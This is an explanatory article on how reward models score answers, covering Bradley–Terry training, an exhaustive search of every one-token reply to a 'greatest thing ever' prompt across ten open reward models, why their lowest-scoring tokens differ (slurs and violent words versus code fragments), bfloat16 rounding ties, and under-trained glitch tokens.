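# What reward models score lowest, and why they differ

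## How a reward model assigns scores and what a lowest score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that answer. Chatbot developers use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. They collect tens of thousands of human comparisons, train a network on them, and then use it to score new answers without human review.

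### From language model to reward model

Every reward model discussed here began as a language model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Gemma, Google's family of openly released models, has about 256,000 entries, and that of Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). Besides ordinary English words, such a list includes pieces of words in many languages and scripts, fragments of computer code, emoji, runs of whitespace and control tokens.

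A language model converts a text into an internal list of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. An output layer then uses the hidden state at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary, which might contain 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, for example, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that output layer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and the method has changed little since. In the common version that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer takes the hidden state at the last token of the combined prompt and answer and produces a single number.

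Everything below the new layer starts as a copy of the base model, the pretrained or instruction-tuned language model the developers began with. The copy keeps the base model's associations between words and, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), some of its leanings about what is valuable.

### Preference pairs, and what the labels stand for

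The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the one that somebody preferred. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

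"Preferred" most often means more helpful (answering well) or more harmless (avoiding harmful content). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gathered a separate dataset for each at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for advice or for help with a task and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training has to treat the reply they picked as the loser. The researchers left both words largely undefined and let the crowdworkers follow their intuitions. They later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs.

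The harmlessness data matter in any study of low scores because they are presumably the main source of abusive or dangerous text in a reward model's training. These data are constructed so that the worse text in each comparison is the rejected one.

The two aims can also conflict within a single pair of replies. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply is more helpful because it is complete and well organised, while the other is safer because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. A reward model with one output must still score one of them higher. Which one depends on how its developers mixed the data and instructed the labellers, so two reward models that both represent "human preferences" may weigh the aims differently. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had labellers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness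 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues measured the conflict directly, though they found that larger models handled both kinds of data better and depended less on the exact proportions.

Developers then use the scores to train a second network, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from the language model it started as.

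### The Bradley–Terry model and its free constant

A label says only which answer won. To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

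The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds.

Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With y_w for the winner of a pair and y_l for the loser, the quantity to minimise is the average over all pairs of

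−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

When the two scores are equal, this loss is about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's, but never reaches it. Lowering the rejected response's score therefore always reduces the loss, if only slightly, and the formula sets no minimum score.

It contains no zero point either. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. Any number will do, and it may be a different number for each prompt. Then

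[ r(x, y_w) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y_l) + c(x) ] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l),

and every probability and every loss stays exactly as it was. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only in this way, and note that preference data cannot tell them apart. Developers can use the freedom for convenience: Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their own labellers averaged zero.

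A raw score therefore means nothing by itself. It is not a probability that the answer is good, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, and getting a probability requires a separate calibration step. For example, among the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined in 2025, the lowest score that one model gives any one-token answer to a certain prompt is −9.625, which is close to the average of −9.274 that another model gives one-token answers to the same prompt.

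Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable either, even within one model. If an answer about cooking scores 2 and an answer about tax law scores 1, the cooking answer is not necessarily better, because the loss does not constrain c(cooking prompt) relative to c(tax prompt). This is because both answers in a training pair usually respond to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in limiting comparisons this way. If labellers also compared answers across prompts, the constants would no longer cancel, and the data would help determine the differences between them.

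### A worked example

One of the prompts in the 2025 study reads "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among the models is a small one with two billion parameters, built from Gemma 2, which Christian and colleagues label R-Gem-2B. Its highest-scoring token is "LOVE", in capitals, at 4.562. Three tokens tie for last place at −9.625: two forms of a word for sexual violence, and a racial slur. The gap is

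4.562 − (−9.625) = 14.187,

and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into

σ(14.187) ≈ 1 − 7 × 10⁻⁷.

Taken literally, the scores imply that people comparing "LOVE" with one of these three words would choose the other word only about once in 1.4 million comparisons.

The direction of the score is surely right, but nobody has measured how large it should be. The answers in preference pairs usually come from a language model that already behaves more or less like an assistant, and such a model almost never replies to a friendly question with a bare slur. As a result, almost none of the labels provide evidence about how to score that reply.

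Sun and colleagues show how little evidence there is even for ordinary answers. In the public chatbot arena, where visitors vote between the replies of two chatbots, the same Bradley–Terry formula ranked 130 chatbots on more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. An answer in a typical preference dataset is compared only once, which is too little to score it on its own wins and losses. The network instead scores it by regression, finding features that winning answers in the data tend to share and extending the pattern to whatever text it receives. This can work well for text similar to the data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, cites a reward model trained only on helpfulness data whose predicted probabilities closely matched people's actual choices, but it also calls reward models an imperfect proxy, especially outside the domain of their training.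 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains statistically that beyond the coverage of the data, many different scores fit the comparisons equally well.

So the gap of 14.187 is an extrapolation and a poor forecast of how people would vote. But the network does produce these scores, and a policy in training that answered with one of these tokens would receive −9.625, whether or not that score reflected any human judgement.

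### "Worst" within a stated set

Raw scores have no fixed zero, so "worst" can only mean lowest-ranked within a stated set of answers to a stated prompt. Adding c(x) shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, which changes the raw numbers but not the ranking. The set must be stated because a larger one may contain a lower-scoring answer. For example, the three tokens at −9.625 are the worst of roughly 256,000 one-token answers to one question, but a longer answer might well score lower. Christian and colleagues call the tokens at the bottom of such a ranking pessimal and those at the top optimal. They find both by exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the vocabulary as the whole answer.

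An answer can land at the bottom for quite different reasons, and the number does not reveal which one applies.

- **It is a wrong answer to the question.** "Misery" is a perfectly good English word and a bad reply to a request for the greatest thing ever. A low score of this kind ought to rise if the question changes to the worst thing ever.
- **It is harmful content.** Slurs and words for atrocities belong here. Harmlessness training gives a reward model grounds to score them low under almost any question, including questions to which they would be accurate replies.
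- **It is not an answer at all.** A fragment of program code offends nobody and makes no claim that could be false. It simply fails as a reply.

Two models by the same developer differ in which of the last two categories dominates their lowest scores. The lowest-scoring tokens in R-Gem-2B are largely words for violence, slurs and profanities. In R-Lla-3B, built from Llama 3.2, they are mostly code fragments, and the lowest is ".assertFalse", from software-testing code, at −11.43. Christian and colleagues attribute the first pattern to harmlessness training and the second to helpfulness training. This is plausible, but it is a guess based on the lists, because the comparison did not include the training data. Many tokens also fit more than one category. "Hitler", which is near the bottom for R-Gem-2B, is a wrong answer to the question and also a name that appears in a lot of hateful text.

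### What RewardBench measures

The ten models in the 2025 study were good reward models by the standard of the time. They came from the leaderboard of RewardBench, the first widely used test for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with two billion parameters.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the choice rests on a reason people can check, such as a bug in the code or a factual mistake. A reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if it scores the chosen one higher by any margin. Its result is the percentage of items it gets right, so random guessing earns 50%. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions and wrong answers that look good at first, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. In the safety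 part, a model must score refusals above dangerous or offensive replies, but it must also score a real answer above a refusal when a harmless question merely contains an alarming word.

Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original. They must pick the one right answer among four, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used, and the domains now include factual accuracy and precise instruction-following. A 27-billion-parameter reward model built from Gemma 2, which ranked second on the older leaderboard when the ten models for the 2025 study were chosen, scores 76.7 overall, with 95.8 on safety but only 37.2 on following precise instructions.

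One new domain, Ties, takes the size of score gaps into account. Its questions have several equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues also found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results when the reward model picked the best of 16 finished answers. The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less well, and policies did markedly worse when the reward model came from a different line of base models than the policy.

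Neither benchmark tests answers near the bottom of the scale. Almost all their rejected answers are ones a chatbot might plausibly give, such as a buggy function, a subtly false paragraph, or an essay on a neighbouring topic. A reward model could get every item right and still rank the quarter of a million one-token answers to a simple question in any order.

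## Scoring every possible one-token answer

Christian and colleagues loosely based their exhaustive token search on an argument by the programmer Bruce Dawson that software functions operating on 32-bit numbers should be tested on all four billion possible inputs, since a computer can get through them. Searching a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens requires far fewer tests.

### The procedure

The search starts with a prompt for which a single token is a reasonable reply. The "greatest thing ever" question calls for a one-word value judgement, so good and bad answers should get clearly different scores.

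The prompt then goes into the model's chat format, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the chatbot's turn begins. Reward models learn from conversations laid out this way, and a bare question followed by a bare word would be unfamiliar input. The token under test stands where the chatbot's whole reply would normally be. In outline:

```
prompt = "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

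for each token t in the model's vocabulary:
    text     = chat_format(prompt, t)     # t is the entire answer
    score[t] = reward_model(text)         # one forward pass

ranking = all tokens, sorted by score
read both ends of ranking
```

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Scoring each token takes a separate pass, so one prompt requires about 256,000 passes on a Gemma-based model and 128,000 on one based on Llama 3. The study's ten models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, together require about 1.8 million passes per prompt. This is feasible because the texts are very short. Christian and colleagues ran the full search on three prompts, which asked for the "greatest", the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

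### The ten models

The table lists the ten models and their ranks on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, when the researchers chose them, and in September 2025, when they used the same models in their second study. The first letter of each label stands for the developer, which in several cases is an account name on a model-sharing site.

| Label | Model | Developer | Base model | Parameters | Rank, Jan 2025 | Rank, Sept 2025 |
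|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-Gem-27B | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | nicolinho | Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 2 | 3 |
| S-Gem-27B-v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3 | 4 |
| S-Gem-27B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork | Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 5 | 6 |
| S-Lla-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 | 11 |
| N-Lla-8B | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | nicolinho | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 11 | 12 |
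| L-Lla-8B | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 13 |
| R-Lla-8B | GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | Ray2333 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17 | 20 |
| R-Lla-3B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B-rewardmodel-ft | Ray2333 | Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 19 | 23 |
| F-Lla-8B-v0.1 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 20 | 24 |
| R-Gem-2B | GRM-Gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | Ray2333 | Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 31 | 40 |

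The ten models are not independent samples, because they come from only five developers and two base families, and two of the Skywork models are successive versions of one product. The models also compute scores differently. ArmoRM rates several aspects of an answer separately and then combines the ratings, while the QRM models use quantile regression to estimate a distribution of rewards. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore may not mean the same thing in every model, even apart from the free constant.

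For their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models and did not add newer open releases such as Skywork-Reward-V2 to the list. They started from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and later used Qwen2.5 (3 billion), a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the full search on each copy. A run of 9,578 steps gives about ten searches, or some 2.5 million forward passes for the Gemma model. Comparing the searches shows how each token's rank changes during training.

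### Why not read a language model's own probabilities?

An ordinary language model would take far less compute to examine, because a single forward pass gives next-token probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which can be sorted in the same way.

Christian and colleagues tried this on ten Gemma language models, five pretrained and five instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned models got the same chat-formatted question as the reward models. The pretrained models, which have no chat format, got a line of plain text with the two speakers labelled. "The" came first in five of the ten lists and "Love" in the other five. "I", "Well" and "What" also ranked high, especially in the pretrained models, and so did the asterisks that mark bold type. Among the more meaningful tokens, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for the pretrained models, but not for the instruction-tuned models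 or the reward models.

The researchers complained that fine-tuned language models put too much weight on common tokens such as "The" and "A". Their own lists support this better for the pretrained models than for the instruction-tuned ones, since four of the five instruction-tuned models ranked "Love" first. They also acknowledge that a differently worded prompt might have given cleaner results.

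Rewording would not remove a more basic difficulty. A next-token probability measures how likely the text is to continue with that token, whereas the reward model in the exhaustive search scores the token as a complete answer. "The" gets a high probability because many sensible replies begin with it. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma ranks the fragments "Sub" and "Emp" high, presumably because they begin "Subjective" and "Empathy".

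The bottom of the probability lists is even less informative. For one pretrained Gemma 2 model, it includes old French spellings such as "étoient", and for the instruction-tuned version, English words printed with the long s of early books. These tokens rank low simply because they are very unlikely to follow an English question. When the researchers added each token's log probabilities under the "best" and "worst" prompts, taboo and toxic words did not collect at the bottom, although they did when reward-model scores were added the same way. Subtracting one log probability from the other worked better, and in the newer and larger models it began to produce a scale from love to despair, much like the one in the reward models.

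In 2026 Christian and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared pairs of language models by the difference in log probability. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in a trillion. The log difference is 6.9, larger than the 3.9 between probabilities of 50% and 1%, though neither model would ever produce the token. The researchers weighted each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. This works well for finding tokens that one model produces more often than the other, but it brings the score of every improbable token close to zero, so it doesn't help in studying the lowest-rated answers, which are nearly all improbable.

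### What the search guarantees, and where it stops

Because the search scores every possible token, the last one in the ranking has the lowest score of any single token for that model, prompt and chat format. The search involves no sampling, so the result does not depend on chance or on a randomness setting. An evaluation that sampled a chatbot's replies might run for years without producing ".assertFalse" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is.

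Scoring every token is guaranteed to find the lowest-scoring answer only among one-token answers. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, and scoring them all would take as much work as 256,000 one-token searches. Some longer answers score lower than any single token. On the "greatest thing" prompt, R-Gem-2B's lowest-scoring token gets −9.625, but a different kind of search found a three-token string that gets −12.586.

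Many words never enter the ranking because they are longer than one token. Common strings have their own tokens, while rarer words are built from pieces. Of the 162 nouns about achievement and relationships that Christian and colleagues used, only 82 were single tokens, in lower case, in both the Gemma and the Llama vocabularies. An insult or the name of an atrocity that needs two tokens cannot appear among the lowest scores, so its absence from the list is not evidence that the model would score it higher.

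Common words can appear several times in a ranking because both vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and often for its capitalised form as well. The number of entries in such a list therefore overstates how many different words it contains. For example, one word for sexual violence fills four of the last 22 places for R-Gem-2B.

Models have different vocabularies, so comparisons between them have to use the tokens that both contain. A rank of 200,000, for example, is possible for Gemma but not for Llama. The 2026 comparison of a Llama model with Gemma models ranks 85,517 tokens, about two thirds of Llama's vocabulary and one third of Gemma's. The lowest token for one model may be missing from the other's vocabulary, which excludes it from the comparison. This matters most for code fragments and pieces of foreign words, which are more likely than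 everyday English words to differ between the two vocabularies.

### From three prompts to 54

A ranking for one question could also depend on how the question is worded. To test this, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions in 2026. Of these, 27 combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good") with three scopes ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. The other 27 use "worst", "most bad" and "most terrible" instead. The 54 versions include the original three prompts.

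A full search on all 54 rewordings would have taken about 97 million forward passes across the ten models, so the researchers scored only words from two psychological dictionaries. One covers achievement and relationships, and the other covers moral ideas such as fairness and loyalty. This cut the work to about 1.2 million scores and let them include words that span several tokens. The differences they were looking for between Llama-based and Gemma-based models appeared across the rewordings.

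This is good evidence that those differences do not depend on the phrase "greatest thing ever". It is weaker evidence about the lowest scores, because the dictionaries contain hardly any of the slurs and code fragments that rank last. The extension therefore does not identify the lowest-scoring tokens for the 51 new prompts. All 54 prompts are also rewordings of two questions, so they do not show whether the same tokens would rank last as replies to a request for a recipe or for medical advice.

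### Rounding and ties

The exact order of the last twenty or so tokens deserves less trust than the printed scores suggest. The 22 lowest tokens for R-Gem-2B have only seven different scores between them:

| Score | Tokens with this score |
|---|---|
| −9.6250 | 3 |
| −9.5625 | 2 |
| −9.5000 | 6 |
| −9.4375 | 3 |
| −9.3750 | 1 |
| −9.3125 | 5 |
| −9.2500 | at least 2 |

(The printed list stops at −9.25, and more tokens may share that score.)

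Neighbouring scores are exactly 1/16 apart, as expected from bfloat16, a number format common in machine learning because it saves memory. Of its 16 bits, one holds the sign, eight hold the size range and seven hold the digits. Seven bits divide the interval between one power of two and the next into 128 equal steps, so a step between 8 and 16 is 8/128, or 1/16. It is 1/32 between 4 and 8, and 1/64 between 2 and 4.

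The scores printed for R-Gem-2B and R-Lla-3B fit the spacing of bfloat16 values at both the top and bottom of the rankings. R-Gem-2B's top score, 4.562 for "LOVE", is 4 and 18/32, and R-Lla-3B's top score, 3.359 for "freedom", is 3 and 23/64. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has steps of 1/128 between 8 and 16, so it is very unlikely that so many float16 scores would have landed on multiples of 1/16. I am still inferring that the scores passed through bfloat16 from the printed numbers of two models, and this may not hold for the other eight.

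If it is right, a score of −9.5 stands for anything from about −9.47 to −9.53, and the order of the six tokens that share it is arbitrary. The actual scores of two tokens printed one step apart might differ by almost nothing or by nearly 1/8. Rounding in each layer of the network could add further error. R-Gem-2B's printed lists sometimes include the same word twice in the same capitalisation, presumably with and without a leading space. The two scores are always either equal or one step apart, so one step is about as much difference as a leading space can make.

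Ties must also be common further up the list. Across the tokens shared by both vocabularies, R-Gem-2B's scores average −5.279 with a standard deviation of 1.4. At least three quarters of any set of numbers lie within two standard deviations of their average. For these scores, bfloat16 can represent only about 227 values in that range, so on average more than 250 tokens share each of those values.

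Software faults can also change scores. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model that mishandled inputs processed in a batch, where copies of the same text should get identical scores. It also mentions a tokenizer that appeared to cut off the last tokens of a text. That might go unnoticed in a long answer, but in this search the last tokens include the entire answer. Nothing indicates that either fault affected Christian and colleagues, who have published their code and output data.

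None of this casts doubt on which kinds of tokens score lowest. R-Gem-2B's lowest score is 4.3 below its average, about 70 steps of 1/16. In R-Lla-3B, ".assertFalse" is two steps below the next token, so its last place is probably real. The order within R-Gem-2B's lowest 22 tokens is in doubt. Rescoring a few hundred of the lowest tokens in a 32-bit format would break most of the ties with very little computation, but the differences would remain very small. The scores of those 22 tokens span 0.375, and by the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of that size means that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 59% of the time.

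## The kinds of content that score lowest

For a prompt asking what the greatest thing ever is, the twenty lowest-scoring tokens in all ten reward models include words for violent or sexual wrongdoing. In five models, these words make up most of the list. In the other five, swear words, code, foreign words or a mixture of subjects take up more of the list than these words do.

### Two models from one developer

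Christian and colleagues concentrate on R-Gem-2B and R-Lla-3B, and print the 22 lowest tokens of each with their scores. Both models come from the developer Ray2333, yet the lists have little in common:

| Kind of token | R-Gem-2B | R-Lla-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or sexual crimes and their perpetrators | 14 | 2 |
| Slurs | 3 | 0 |
| Swear words | 1 | 0 |
| Names of social groups | 1 | 2 |
| Program code | 0 | 18 |
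| Other | 3 | 0 |

R-Gem-2B's list includes "killers" and "massacres" (both −9.312), "murderers" (−9.5) and two versions of "Hitler" (−9.5 and −9.562). It also includes three slurs, one racial, one homophobic and one aimed at people with intellectual disabilities. "Ransomware" (−9.375) refers to a crime, but "pathologist" (−9.25) is harder to explain. It may score low because pathologists often appear in writing about murder and disease, but this is a guess.

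In R-Lla-3B's list, ".startswith" (−11.00), "(struct" (−10.93) and ".setText" (−10.75) score slightly higher than ".assertFalse" (−11.43), as do several long runs of asterisks or hash signs, which programmers use to set off comments. The few entries that are not code include "jihadists" (−11.06) and a word for sexual violence (−10.68).

The two models differ less than these lists suggest. A list of 22 tokens covers less than 0.02% of Llama's vocabulary, so a small shift in scores could change most of the list. In R-Lla-3B, the word for sexual violence scores only 0.75 higher than the code fragment ".assertFalse". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people would choose the word 68% of the time. R-Lla-3B therefore scores the word as one of the worst possible answers, and sixteen code fragments score slightly lower.

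Vocabulary also accounts for part of the contrast. Christian and colleagues made a second set of lists using only tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. ".assertFalse" and ".startswith" both drop out, which means that R-Gem-2B never had the chance to rank them as single tokens. With the shared tokens alone, fewer than half of R-Lla-3B's lowest twenty are code or stray punctuation, and words such as "murderers", "shootings" and "slaves" come in. R-Gem-2B's list still has no code in it, although Gemma's vocabulary contains plenty, so some of the difference is real. (One of the words that comes into R-Gem-2B's list is "neoliberal".)

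### All ten lists

The next table gives the main kind of content among the twenty lowest-scoring tokens in each model's full vocabulary. Sorting the tokens into kinds is partly a matter of judgement, especially for N-Gem-27B.

| Model | Main kind of content | Examples | Also present |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-Gem-27B | Mixed: violence and ordinary words | "assaults", "airlines", "semesters" | An ethnic slur, in last place |
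| S-Gem-27B-v0.2 | Moral wrongs, many of them sexual | "trafficking", "kidnapping", "underage" | "segregation" |
| S-Gem-27B | Moral wrongs, about half in other languages | "homicidio", "tortura", "underage" | Comment marks from code |
| S-Lla-8B-v0.2 | Other: places in conflict, drugs and tobacco | "Crimea", "opioids", "cigarettes" | Web markup |
| N-Lla-8B | Foreign words | Persian for "war" and "September", Korean for "politics" | Web markup, sexual terms |
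| L-Lla-8B | Profanity and sexual insults | Eight forms of one swear word | "fascism", "covid" |
| R-Lla-8B | Moral wrongs | "manslaughter", "Theft", "genocide" | Two words for prostitution |
| R-Lla-3B | Code | ".assertFalse", ".startswith", "(struct" | "jihadists" |
| F-Lla-8B-v0.1 | Moral wrongs | "terrorism", "terrorists", "racism" | "Democrats", "Republicans" |
| R-Gem-2B | Moral wrongs | "killers", "murderers", "Hitler" | Slurs, "ransomware" |

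R-Lla-3B is the only model whose list is mostly code. The lists for N-Lla-8B and S-Lla-8B-v0.2 each contain about four pieces of markup, and the list for S-Gem-27B contains three comment marks. The remaining lists contain at most one piece of code. R-Gem-2B is thus fairly typical of the ten models and R-Lla-3B is an exception, which is easy to miss when comparing only those two.

Many of the lowest tokens refer to sensitive subjects but are not abusive. In S-Lla-8B-v0.2, "Syria", "Venezuela" and "Taliban" are near the bottom, along with the examples in the table. In F-Lla-8B-v0.1, the names of both main American parties appear twice, so the list is not evidence of a partisan lean. "Homophobic" is among the lowest twenty in four models, and "racism" or "racist" in three, though people mostly use these words to condemn prejudice. The models may score such words low because of the subject, or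 just because racism is a wrong answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Responses to that question alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Some entries are only fragments of words. "Suic" is among the lowest twenty in four models, and "genoc" and "massac" also appear. These fragments presumably score low because of the words they usually begin, since tens of thousands of others are also nonsense as complete answers but score higher.

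Translations support the same conclusion. In S-Gem-27B, nine of the lowest twenty tokens are Spanish, French or Indonesian, and nearly all of them mean something like murder, torture, slavery or dictatorship. Christian and colleagues note that reward models learn mainly from English data. Labellers' choices between Indonesian replies are therefore unlikely to have taught the model to score "pembunuhan" (killing) so low. More likely, training lowered the scores of English words about killing, and the Indonesian word's score fell too because the base model associates it with them.

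The foreign words in N-Lla-8B's list are harder to explain this way. The Persian and Russian words for "war", the Arabic name for Iraq, and the Persian word for "oil" could all come from news about wars, but the list also includes the Persian words for "September" and "skin". N-Gem-27B has the strangest list, even though it ranked highest of the ten on the RewardBench leaderboard. Its list includes plural nouns like "semesters" and past-tense verbs like "glanced", which are awkward replies to the question, but thousands of other plurals and past-tense verbs would be awkward too.

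### Do the aims of training explain the difference?

Christian and colleagues attribute R-Gem-2B's low scores for violent words and slurs to harmlessness training, and R-Lla-3B's low scores for code to helpfulness training. If they are right, R-Lla-3B should have learned less about harmlessness than R-Gem-2B did.

Ray2333's published information about the training data gives this a little support. Ray2333 trained these models in two stages, each on a different preference dataset. The final stage for R-Lla-8B used a dataset from Skywork, according to *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*, the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. R-Gem-2B finished on a cleaned version of the same dataset, and R-Lla-3B probably finished on Skywork data too, judging by its similar name.

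The first stages used different data. For R-Gem-2B, the developer's Hugging Face page lists a data mixture whose name ends in "safe_pku", which suggests that it included safety comparisons from Peking University. For the Llama 3.2 model that became R-Lla-3B, the developer used a dataset called preference_700K, which may well contain safety data, although its name doesn't indicate any.

If the extra safety data had made R-Gem-2B more sensitive to harm, its safety score on RewardBench ought to be higher. The scores that the developer reports on Hugging Face do not show this:

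| Model | Safety | Reasoning, including code | Code among the lowest twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Gem-2B | 92.2 | 91.2 | 0 |
| R-Lla-3B | 92.7 | 94.6 | 16 |
| R-Lla-8B | 90.8 | 93.6 | 0 |

R-Lla-3B does slightly better on safety than R-Gem-2B. It was also ahead after the first stage of training, by 88.2 to 86.9, even though R-Gem-2B's dataset was the one with "safe" in its name. RewardBench compares plausible replies, not single tokens, so these figures cannot settle whether R-Lla-3B learned less about harmful content, but they give no sign that it did.

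R-Lla-8B is a more serious problem for the explanation. Like R-Lla-3B, it comes from the same developer and has a Llama base model, but its twenty lowest-scoring tokens are almost all words for crimes and perpetrators, and none are code. It also has the lowest safety score of the three models, so a bottom list full of violent words is evidently not a reliable sign of unusually strong harmlessness training.

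Two Skywork models, S-Gem-27B-v0.2 and S-Lla-8B-v0.2, have the same version number and presumably very similar training data. The lowest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based model are mostly about sexual crime, while those in the Llama-based model are about wars, drugs and tobacco. A change in Skywork's aims is very unlikely to explain this difference. The models differ in both size and base model, and the base model probably matters here.

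Data can also affect which items score lowest. S-Gem-27B and S-Gem-27B-v0.2 have the same developer, base model and size, and "underage" comes last in both. But the earlier version also has Spanish and Indonesian words for killing and three comment marks near the bottom, while the later version has mainly English words for sexual crimes and no comment marks. Skywork's cleaning of its preference data probably caused the change, so even a modest data revision can apparently replace most of the lowest-scoring items without any change of aim.

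Helpfulness also fails to explain why R-Lla-3B scores code fragments lower than other useless replies. Llama's vocabulary contains many random syllables and runs of spaces, and these score poorly too because they are useless answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. One possible reason code scores lower is that ".assertFalse" looks like an unfinished line, and labellers comparing programming answers would tend to reject broken code. A syllable from a foreign word would not resemble a rejected answer in the same way. Nobody has checked this explanation against the preference data.

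R-Gem-2B also gives low scores to text that isn't harmful. The three-token string that it scores lower than any individual token is code. A reader who saw only the one-token lists would think this model gives its lowest scores only to violence and slurs.

Harmlessness training is still a good explanation for why violent and abusive words score near the bottom in all ten models. It is a much weaker explanation for why R-Lla-3B's list is full of code and R-Lla-8B's is not.

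### Rarely trained tokens

Code fragments might instead score low because the base model never learned what they mean. Developers usually choose a model's vocabulary before they train it, and often use different text for the two steps. A string that is common in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token, but it may hardly occur in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained. Others call them glitch tokens, because they can make a chatbot produce garbled or unrelated text. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

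The mechanism involves embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input of a network. Most of the models that Land and Bartolo examined have separate embeddings for input and output, so training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. The input embedding of a token that never occurs stays close to its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which steadily reduces a network's numbers unless training pushes them back up.

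Land and Bartolo used this to find under-trained tokens. In models with separate input and output embeddings, they looked for input embeddings close to zero. In models such as Gemma, which use the same embeddings for both, they looked for tokens whose embeddings resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They took the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. They also checked their indicators on OLMo, an open language model whose training data they could search for token counts, and found that low values corresponded to rare tokens.

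Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 of the 2,540 tokens they tested in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 3,161 of the 5,117 they tested in the 2-billion-parameter version of the first Gemma.

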